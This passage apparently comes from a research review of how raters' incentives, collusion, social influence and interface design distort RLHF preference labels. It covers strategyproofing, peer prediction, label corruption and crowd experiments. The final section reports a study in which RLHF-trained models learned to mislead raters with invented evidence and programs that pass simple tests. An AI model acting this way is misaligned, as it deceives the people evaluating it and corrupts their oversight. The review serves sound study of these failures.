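Making a training method strategyproof, so that no rater can gain by misreporting, can severely limit how it uses feedback. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a strategyproof voting rule can elect at least three different candidates, it must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's first choice always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this result to training by treating an election as a training problem. Candidates become responses, and voters become raters who each value their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either obey one rater or always choose between the same two responses.

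Both kinds of strategyproof method can choose badly. With 100 raters, the dictator's favourite response might be worth 1 to her and nothing to the other 99, while her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then picks a response with a total value of 1 over one with a total value of almost 100. A method that always chooses between the same two responses fails if nobody likes either. In the worst case, therefore, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, and collecting more labels does not help.

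Choosing the dictator at random is fairer and still strategyproof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof method. But random dictatorship has the same worst case. If 100 raters each have a different favourite response and share a close second choice, the randomly chosen rater will pick a response that only she values, even though the second choice would have pleased everyone.

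These worst cases arise only when raters want very different things. Where raters mostly agree, as they might about whether a summary is accurate, any one of them could decide for the rest with little loss. The 1/k limit means that a strategyproof method can't guarantee good results for every set of raters, but it doesn't determine how well such a method would perform with real ones.

### A method based on medians

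Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to features of a response, such as humour or length, and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the labels.

The main assumption is that a policy can have any combination of features, so that making a model funnier never forces it to be less accurate. The policy then uses as much of a feature as possible if the median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. A rater who likes jokes therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. If the median weight on jokes is positive, the policy already jokes as much as possible. If it is negative, her own weight is already above the median, so raising it will not move the median. Pretending to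 dislike jokes could only hurt her, because it could lower the median but not raise it.

That argument assumes the developer knows the reported weights exactly. In practice, the method estimates them from noisy labels, and the errors give raters a small incentive to misreport. The most a rater can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels she gives, so four times as many labels would halve it. Her comparisons must also be varied enough to reveal her opinion of every policy that could result, including policies that only a dishonest rater would want.

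The loss of welfare has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). Hiring more raters (k) reduces the first part but increases the second, unless each rater also supplies more labels (n). If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must give four times as many labels to keep the second part the same. This differs greatly from the usual practice of collecting one label per pair and fitting a single model.

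The first part also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as more raters join, which isn't true when opinions are skewed. If 60 raters give jokes a weight of −1 and 40 give them a weight of 3, the median is −1 but the average is 0.6. The method would remove the jokes, although keeping them would produce more welfare. A median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, even when those feelings are sincere.

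### When several raters collude

Kleine Buening and colleagues define a strategyproof method as one that gives no single rater a reason to misreport, whatever the others do. That rules out lone manipulators even in a pool full of liars, but two raters may still gain by lying together. Suppose three raters place these values on two features, and the developer uses the median of their reports:

| Rater | Value of jokes | Value of emoji |
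|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 3 |
| Chloe | −3 | −3 |

If all three are honest, both medians are −1, and the model uses neither jokes nor emoji. If Ana and Ben instead agree to falsely report a weight of 1 for each other's favourite, both medians rise to 1 and the model uses both features. Ana and Ben each gain 2 (3 − 1), while Chloe loses 6. If Ana lied alone, the model would use emoji but not jokes, and she would be worse off. The guarantee against individual manipulation therefore holds throughout, but Ana and Ben still profit at Chloe's expense by colluding.

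One person who controls both accounts would not need to negotiate. In the theory, each account is a rater, so the guarantee applies to people only if the developer verifies identities.

A strategyproof method also does not filter out sincere mistakes. Someone who believes the misleading video about microwave ovens reports her preferences truthfully when she gives a low rating to a chatbot that contradicts it.

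### Paying raters to report truthfully

Payments are another way to change incentives. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that, without payments, groups reporting their preferences to a developer would usually gain by misreporting. One family of remedies charges participants for the losses their reports impose on others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) relates these remedies to Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions. In the humour example, switching from A to B leaves the accuracy lover 0.5 worse off. If the humour lover has to pay that amount, she ends up with 0.25 by lying, compared with 0.5 by being honest.

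Raters can avoid this charge by colluding. If two raters both claim an enormous preference for B, removing either one's report still leaves B the winner, so neither appears to have caused the loss and neither pays. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical in many real applications, and a company seems unlikely to charge its crowd workers for their opinions.

Peer prediction, which pays each rater according to how her report compares with other raters' reports, is more practical. It suits preference labels because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains, there is usually no true label to check them against, and the finished model's quality is a late and noisy measure of any one rater's effort.

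In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version for comparisons. One rater compares responses A and B, a second compares C and B, and a third compares C and A. If the first rater thinks A is better than B, she should expect other people to think so too, and therefore expect C to do better against B than against A. When she chooses A, she receives 2 units if the second rater prefers C to B and the third prefers A to C. She loses 2 units if both choose the other way, and otherwise gets nothing. The payments are reversed if she chooses B.

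Suppose that A beats C 70% of the time and C beats B 70% of the time. On average, the first rater then earns 0.8 by choosing A, loses 0.8 by choosing B, and earns nothing by choosing at random. Chen and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, each rater does best by being honest too. They also prove that no strategy adopted by all the raters pays more than honesty, although they would earn the same if they all reversed every answer.

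To test the scheme, Chen and colleagues took existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people and calculated what each person would have earned. They chose people of similar age and background so that their tastes would fit the theory's assumptions. More than 75% would have made money with their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Because the rankings already existed, the test shows that honest answers would usually have made money, but not how people would have behaved if they had known about the payments.

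*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a 2014 study in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They quickly settled on untruthful reports, which paid more than honest ones. People with no financial reason to be truthful answered more honestly. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, designed their game so that no strategy shared by all raters could pay more than honesty.

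Raters who divide up roles are harder to stop. In the comparison scheme, the second rater could agree to always choose C over B and the third to always choose A over C, which would guarantee the first rater 2 units for choosing A. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such coordination might pay better than honesty, but think it is too complicated to arise naturally. It is much simpler for one person who controls many accounts and cares only about their total earnings. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) singles out this case because the accounts can share profits without any money changing hands.

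Random assignment also helps here, because colluders can't divide up roles if they don't know whose answers will determine whose pay. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) recommends assigning tasks at random and shuffling the labels that identify tasks and workers, so that workers can't agree to lie only about certain tasks. But no scheme is likely to stop every form of collusion, according to *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of systems in which people evaluate one another.

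Payments also work only if raters want the money. Chen and colleagues' model leaves out raters who want to distort the result, and a political campaigner might give up a few cents per label to change what a chatbot tells millions of people. Even for raters who do want the money, the form of payment matters. Most peer-prediction schemes make honesty pay best on average, but a worker who gets a bonus only for a very high score may prefer a riskier strategy. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found that no existing scheme protects against this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

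Peer prediction can make shared error worse. If a video has convinced nearly everyone that A is better than B, the scheme pays raters for choosing A just as it would if A really were better. In the example, a rater who knows that the video is wrong and that her peers believe it would lose an average of 0.8 units per label by choosing B, so she has a reason to choose A too.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to AI models instead of human raters. They scored each model's answer by how much it helped another model, the "expert", predict the other models' answers. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an eight-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even when the expert was about one-sixtieth of its size. They argue that a well-informed answer also helps predict where others will go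 wrong, which would give true answers some advantage over popular mistakes. But their guarantee for participants with different beliefs assumes a large pool drawn independently from one population, which coordinated raters are not.

A developer who can establish the right answer to some questions may not need peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studied a simpler scheme that checks a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluator, pays for agreement on those and pays a fixed amount for the rest. It gave stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction schemes while using the trusted evaluator less. It should also work against collusion, because colluders can't control the evaluator's answers. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) argues that collusion can't be detected without some correct answers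 for comparison. Checking reports against a trusted evaluator works only for questions where such an evaluator exists and has not seen the same video as the raters.

### Learning from partly corrupted labels

Other work assumes that some labels are bad and tries to limit the damage. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that an attacker has corrupted a fraction ε of the data, and gives training methods with a guaranteed limit on the loss. This limit is almost proportional to ε if the data cover all the possible behaviours well, but proportional to ε^(1/4) under a weaker condition on coverage. In the weaker case, reducing the limit to a tenth would require reducing ε by a factor of 10,000. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to several agents with separate preferences,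 and one of its guarantees is proportional to √ε.

Unlike strategyproof methods and peer prediction, these methods protect against collusion directly. Their protection holds however the attacker chooses the bad labels, so it makes no difference whether the labels come from one person or a thousand who planned together. But it holds only on average over all prompts, so it does little against colluders who target one rare topic.

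In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied learning from recorded rewards rather than preference labels and proved that some loss is unavoidable. In the worst case, the loss is at least proportional to ε times the number of features, even if the attacker changes only the rewards. They also proved that when the data cover some behaviours poorly, no method can adapt to an unknown amount of corruption, so a method must be given ε in advance.

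A shared error makes ε especially hard to estimate. If flattery moves one rater in ten from a correction to an endorsement, it effectively corrupts 10% of the labels on every prompt where it operates. When the labels split 60 to 40 in favour of the endorsement, the raters' unbiased judgment might have been 50 to 50, with a tenth of the labels changed, or 60 to 40, with none changed. Both cases produce identical datasets, so no algorithm could distinguish them from the labels alone.

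## Experiments on crowds that share information

Preference labels alone can't reveal a shared error, but an experimenter who knows the right answer or controls what each person sees can measure one. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. For two questions they received no new information between rounds, for two they saw the group's average from the previous round, and for two they saw everyone's answers. Students earned money for accurate guesses in every round and could not gain by misleading the others.

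The first guesses were very uneven. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the average guess was 2,644 because a few students guessed enormous numbers. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged each group by the geometric mean of its guesses, which is calculated from the average of their logarithms and so reduces the effect of the largest ones. The geometric mean for population density was 132.

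When students saw other people's answers, their guesses moved closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, and the students became more confident. A developer who treated close agreement or confident raters as signs of accuracy would have trusted these groups more after the exchange, although they were hardly more accurate.

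The experiment was small and left out persuasion, authority and argument, all of which affect opinions outside a laboratory. Even so, there was a little manipulation. Lorenz and colleagues discarded four guesses as "fun moves" in which students typed absurdly large numbers to see how far the displayed average would jump or to draw a steep line on everybody's graph.

### Planted votes and false popularity

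For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor worked with an unnamed news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave randomly chosen comments a single fake vote each and compared them with comments they had left alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

A fake up-vote made a positive rating 32% more likely and raised the comment's final score by 25%. A fake down-vote had no lasting effect. It made some readers more likely to vote down, but it made even more vote up, apparently because they thought the comment had been treated unfairly. The fake votes were assigned at random, so differences in comment quality can't explain the results.

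*The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the average score on the site was only 1.9. A 25% increase therefore added perhaps half a vote to a typical comment's score. But comments with a fake up-vote were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10. The fake votes brought in more voters and also changed opinions, since people who tended to vote negatively began to vote positively.

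Aral concludes that a site can delete fake reviews, but the honest reviews they influenced will remain. This applies equally to coordinated raters, so a developer who removes fifty fraudulent votes a month after they arrived may keep hundreds of sincere votes from people who saw the inflated score. Hiding the scores at first would prevent this, and Reddit gave its moderators that option in 2013.

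Readers on other sites may not resist fake down-votes as these readers did. Readers of this site already tended to vote up, and the effect of a fake up-vote varied with the topic. On a site where people mostly vote to complain, fake down-votes might sway later voters as easily as fake up-votes did here.

Voters can also skew each other's choices when nobody is trying to manipulate them. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the worlds could differ only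 because of who happened to arrive early and what they chose.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than they were among visitors who saw no counts, and the hits differed from world to world. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the visitors who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When they repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity instead of scattered over a grid, success became even more unequal and harder to predict. Some of that increase may have come from the songs' positions rather than other visitors' opinions, because people tend to start at the top of a list.

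Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results in a pool of participants who differed considerably in age, behaviour and taste. In another version of the experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) swapped the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa, then let 12,207 people use the site. For most songs the false popularity became real, but this did not hold for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered.

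A manipulator would therefore do better to promote a mediocre response than a terrible one, and to do it early. A platform that shows running totals also runs each vote only once, so its operator can see which response won but not whether it would have won again if the same people had voted in a different order.

### Exchanges that improved accuracy

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) were surprised by the Zurich result, because earlier research on structured group discussion had mostly found benefits. They suspected that people need to hear reasons as well as numbers. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* reports their experiment, in which University of Pennsylvania students answered 16 questions, such as the height of the tallest building. There were three conditions, each with more than 90 students. In two of them, groups of eight to ten people saw each other's first guesses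 and discussed the question in an online chat for 90 seconds before guessing again. In the third, each person guessed twice alone.

After discussion, individual guesses improved significantly on 75% of the questions, while people who worked alone did not improve on any. For the 2,723-foot building, the typical error fell from 1,723 to 1,148 feet in groups whose members were paid for their own accuracy. Disagreement also shrank on more than 80% of the questions. But Gürçay and colleagues measured the error of individual guesses, whereas Lorenz and colleagues had measured the error of the group's combined answer. Individual guesses can improve without changing the combined answer.

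Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online, put them in groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered three times. In 13 decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. In 13 centralised groups, one person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. Eight control groups received no information about other people's answers.

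In the decentralised groups, the spread of the answers fell by 43%, much as it had in Zurich, but the group average also became more accurate. Its error fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first guesses, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. In the control groups, the error barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. Becker and colleagues link the modest improvement, about 11%, to who changed their minds. People with worse first guesses revised them more than others did, even when the averages they saw were equally far from their own guesses. This moved the group average towards the answers of the better-informed people.

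In the centralised groups, the change in error depended on the central person's first guess. If her guess lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. If it lay on the other side, as it did for 27 of the 57 estimates, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Choosing a better central person would have been difficult, because accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another, with an average correlation of about 0.04 or less.

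### Less diversity with the same accuracy

The experiments seem to disagree because a loss of diversity is easy to mistake for a loss of accuracy. An identity that Lorenz and colleagues call the diversity prediction theorem connects the two:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the guesses

Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people guess 60, 80, 100 and 120. The table shows what can happen when they see each other's guesses.

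| What the four people do | Final guesses | Group average | Variance | Average squared error of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their first guesses | 60, 80, 100, 120 | 90 | 500 | 600 |
| Move halfway to the group average | 75, 85, 95, 105 | 90 | 125 | 225 |
| Move halfway to the lowest guess | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 75 | 125 | 750 |
| Move halfway to the highest guess | 90, 100, 110, 120 | 105 | 125 | 150 |

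The variance falls from 500 to 125 in each of the last three rows. The group's average stays 10 away from the truth in the first of these rows, ends up 25 away in the second and 5 away in the third. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show whether the average got closer to the truth.

The second row is close to what Lorenz and colleagues found. If diversity fell and the group's error didn't, the individuals must have become more accurate. Becker's dissertation (2018), which has the same title as the paper, cites a 2011 reanalysis by Farrell that confirmed this in the Zurich data. Becker also calculates that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement his model predicts. Lorenz and colleagues noticed a slight fall in the group's error, especially when students saw only the average, but they attribute it to coincidence. The ordinary average was much too high and the geometric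 mean slightly too low, so showing students the ordinary average pulled the geometric mean up toward the true value.

The effect of an influential person also depends on how the first guesses are distributed. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that centralisation can't be considered on its own. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those in Zurich and Becker's. Groups did better with evenly spread influence when the first guesses followed a roughly symmetrical bell curve, and with concentrated influence when a few guesses were extremely high.

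Suppose nine people correctly guess 100 and the tenth guesses 10,000, so the group's average is 1,090. If everyone then moves halfway towards the guess of one person chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that this person guessed 100, in which case the average falls to 595. Concentrated influence helps here because it reduces the weight of the wild guess, though taking the median would be a simpler way to do that.

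Almaatouq and colleagues assume that everyone is equally likely to become the influential person. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a manipulator would try to become that person. If the person who guessed 10,000 ran the channel that the others watch, the average in this example would rise to 5,545.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) points out that when a crowd shares a bias, exchanging answers makes people cluster more tightly around the wrong one. It proposes improving the estimate by taking account of how strongly each person resists other people's answers. This proposal fits Becker's finding that better-informed people revise less. It would be dangerous in a pool with coordinated raters, who also refuse to change their answers, but for a different reason.

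### Questions that mislead people separately

Keeping raters apart does not stop them from making the same mistake if the question itself is misleading. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If one chatbot response says 10 cents and another says 5, hundreds of raters working separately could prefer the wrong one, and each would feel she had worked it out herself.

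*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments in which participants answered anonymously, received very little information about other people's choices and could then revise their own. The experimenters distinguished difficult questions, which people know they can't answer, from tricky ones, which people answer confidently and wrongly. A group's final performance depended strongly on how tricky the question was, and more on the question than on the participants. Most of the learning was by people who had admitted they were undecided. Few people are undecided on a tricky question, so there are few left to learn, and the confident majority they would learn from is wrong.

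The other experiments also contain shared errors, though they were not designed to produce them. Before students in Zurich saw one another's guesses, their median estimate was 4,000 for the number of assaults in Switzerland in 2006, when the true figure was 9,272, and 300 kilometres for the length of the border with Italy, which is 734 kilometres. In Gürçay and colleagues' experiment, people in the discussion groups estimated the percentage of Americans who had a pet, which was 63%. They were typically wrong by 23 percentage points before the discussion and by 23 to 25 points afterwards. Discussion can spread knowledge that somebody in the group has, but it may do little when almost everyone starts from the same wrong impression.

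How often crowds go wrong in this way depends on the question. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* describes an experiment that collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. The crowd's answer was better than the average participant's, but its accuracy varied widely from question to question, and showing people other answers sometimes lowered that accuracy. A developer who measures a pool's accuracy on ordinary questions therefore learns little about its accuracy on tricky ones.

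If people make the same mistakes, adding a judge who makes different ones may help more than adding another person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a method in which a person and an AI system judge a case independently. If the two disagree, a second person decides. On six existing datasets about skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrests, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgments.

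Some of that gain came from the AI systems' accuracy rather than their independence. In Berger and colleagues' calculations, adding a system that is less accurate than the people usually makes the result worse, though it can still help if the people's decisions are strongly correlated and the system's are not. A system trained on the same people's judgments would probably share many of their mistakes and lose this advantage.

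### From estimates to preference labels

None of these experiments asked people to compare chatbot responses. Most of the laboratory questions have a numerical answer, and much of the benefit that Becker and colleagues found came from people gradually adjusting their numbers. A rater who must pick one of two responses can't adjust her answer slightly towards her neighbours' answers. Becker's dissertation listed the effect of social influence on such either-or beliefs as unexplored. The experiments on tricky questions are more like this kind of rating, because their participants chose between fixed answers. They suggest that sharing information would help on a factual comparison only when the first impression is not misleading.

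Many comparisons of chatbot responses are questions of taste with no correct answer, and for these the song experiment is a better guide than the estimates of murders and border lengths. Salganik and colleagues had no measure of which song was best, so their standard was what people chose when they couldn't see anyone else's choices. A developer who wants to know which of two poems users like could use the same standard, and by that standard visible vote counts distort the result even if every voter is honest.

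Paid labellers usually work apart, so they are unlikely to follow each other as readers of the news site did. But they use the same interface, follow the same instructions and may have read or watched the same things before work, so the evidence from misleading questions is more relevant to them. People who rate in public can also see others' opinions on the site or in a group chat. If a popular post says that one response is better, the next thousand voters may sincerely agree, and investigators who later find that the post was part of a campaign cannot recover how those people would otherwise have voted.

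## Experiments on how interfaces and models sway raters

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well raters keep track of their own choices on a labelling screen. Fifty people recruited through the website Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset of preference labels. After half of the comparisons, a new page displayed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the response the person had rejected.

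People objected on only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. In one swapped trial, the two responses explained why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The rater chose the one about the devil's association with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, in which Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and the moon. The rater praised it for being specific and accurate.

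The 91% figure probably overstates how oblivious raters were. Wu sorted their written reasons by content, mostly using AI models. The reasons fitted the response on the page in 42 of the swapped trials and the response the rater had actually chosen in 69. Most of the other reasons were too vague to classify. Nine people who had not objected to any of their four swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some raters may have noticed a swap but seen little point in objecting, since they were paid to finish the task.

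Raters evidently don't check records of their own judgments very carefully. If a software fault or an intruder changed labels in a database, asking raters to confirm them would catch few of the changes. The experiment is weaker evidence that raters' preferences are unstable, because nobody rated the same pair twice. Wu leaves that test to future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels on only 56.1% of pairs, but two people with stable preferences can still disagree.

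The experiment also did not test a coordinated attack. Nobody pushed the raters towards a particular kind of answer, and Wu's site recorded each choice before the swap, so the swaps did not affect the labels. Random swaps in the labels would act mostly as noise, although Wu's separate tests on reward models suggest that they do more harm on close pairs. To bias the labels, an attacker would have to reverse only those that favoured one kind of response, and anyone with that much control over the page could edit the labels directly.

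Showing people a false record of their choices might also change what they choose later. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people picked one of two faces, were shown the other as their choice, and accepted it. They carried the false preference into later choices. In another experiment, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. If a labelling site repeatedly showed raters records falsely saying they had preferred the more flattering response, some might come to prefer it, though Wu did not test this with chatbot responses.

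### What the screen displays and asks

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately tried to influence raters. They taught people a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing 1 point for every move and gaining 1 for every coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared pairs of short paths. Suppose one path collects two coins but leads away from the destination, while the other collects none and leads straight toward it. A rater could reasonably prefer the first for its higher score so far or the second for its better decisions. A training algorithm that assumes raters use one of these standards will misinterpret the choices of those who use the other.

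Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting raters to judge paths by a particular standard. In one experiment, they showed raters each path's score so far or its regret, which measures how far the moves fall short of the best possible play, but did not tell them to use the number. In another, they trained raters to judge by one of these two standards, with practice and feedback. In the third, they changed only the question, asking different raters "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

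| Intervention | Standard it encouraged | Raters in the group | Labels that fitted the standard without it | Labels that fitted the standard with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Score so far | 39 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training the raters | Score so far | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training the raters | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
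| Rewording the question | Score so far | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters a number on the screen shifted their labels by 20 to 27 percentage points, even though they all already knew the rules of the game. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking about immediate outcomes shifted the labels by about 10 points, but asking about decision-making had no effect, perhaps because most raters already judged the paths that way. On a map where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, neither rewording significantly increased the use of the standard it was meant to encourage.

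The training and wording results come from very few people. Each group in the wording experiment had nine raters with about 50 labels each, and the significance tests treat those labels as independent. If labels from the same rater had a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, the 450 labels in a group would carry as much information as about 76 independent ones. Some of the 10-point shift could therefore be due to which nine people were in each group.

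Raters who had learned to judge by the score so far followed that rule in three-quarters of their labels, though they only partly believed in it. When asked how often they agreed with it, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they gave an average answer of 4.2. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted this compliance because it lets the algorithm interpret the labels correctly. But whoever writes the instructions for a pool of raters could use the same methods to steer the pool towards a bad standard.

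The difference between these two standards matters less for ordinary chatbot labels. It mostly disappears when a rater judges a single complete response, because there is no later play to consider. It would matter more for AI agents that work on long tasks, if raters had to judge them partway through.

Raters' beliefs about an AI system's abilities also affect their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer road away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while one who doubts its driving will prefer the longer road. In an experiment, priming human raters with different ideas of what the system could do significantly changed their preferences. An advertising campaign that exaggerated a system's abilities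 might therefore shift the labels of everyone who had seen it, even if it never mentioned the behaviour they later judged.

### Raters who know they are teaching a machine

People may also judge differently when they know that their judgments will train an AI system. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023). In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection, neither gets anything. The study had 213 people each respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Treiman and colleagues told 110 of them that their decisions would train an AI system they would face in a later session.

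People who thought they were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $1 to $3. The two groups accepted offers of $4 to $6 equally often. The same happened in a second experiment, where only other people would face the AI. Participants gave up little money to teach it fairness. Their bonus in the first experiment was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average.

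*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported the same shift in five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some participants later played again after learning that their answers would not train anything. Those who had trained the AI before kept rejecting unfair offers, apparently out of habit, so a rater's changed behaviour can outlast the instruction that caused it.

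In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI would learn to respond to offers instead of making them. Some participants expected to make those offers themselves, so they could have profited by teaching it to accept unfair ones. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they acted on an intuition about fairness instead of working out what would pay best.

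These participants had not coordinated, but on average they shifted in the same direction because they shared a norm. Whether the shift is an error depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. It distorts labels meant to show how people ordinarily behave. But if the raters have authority to decide how an AI should treat people, the answers they give while teaching it may be the better guide. A campaigner could easily exploit the effect by reminding sympathetic users that their clicks will train the model.

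### A model that learns to convince its raters

A model's responses change throughout training in whatever direction raters reward, while a labelling screen changes only when somebody redesigns it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this change in responses affected people's ability to judge them. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they could consult the story. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The raters judged responses from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

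For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate before RLHF | Raters' error rate after RLHF | Wrong responses accepted before | Wrong responses accepted after |
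|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved of the responses 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The two columns on accepted responses cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so wrong responses had become more convincing.

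Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely on tests. Faulty programs could now pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. Raters took no less care than before, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 before training.

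If raters judge independently and each is wrong more than half the time, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. For example, if 101 independent raters each had the average error rate from the top row of the table on some question, their majority would be right about 93% of the time before RLHF and about 4% afterwards. These are not estimates for the experiment, because real questions vary in difficulty.

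Training also makes raters' mistakes more alike. If a clumsy wrong answer fools 20% of raters and a polished wrong answer to the same question fools 70%, the polished one earns more reward, so the model learns to produce it. Everyone who rates the model then sees the same style of argument, even if no two raters see the same response. With five independent raters, a majority would accept the clumsy answer about 6% of the time and the polished one about 84% of the time. Extra raters therefore protect mainly against the mistakes that training already removes.

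The experiment provides some evidence that raters shared errors. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two versions of the story task, and for 90% in the programming task. In the programming task, two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If the raters had shared only some ability to recognise a correct program, their verdicts would have correlated at about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). They must also have been responding to other features, such as whether the programs passed simple tests.

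### Faults in the training set-up

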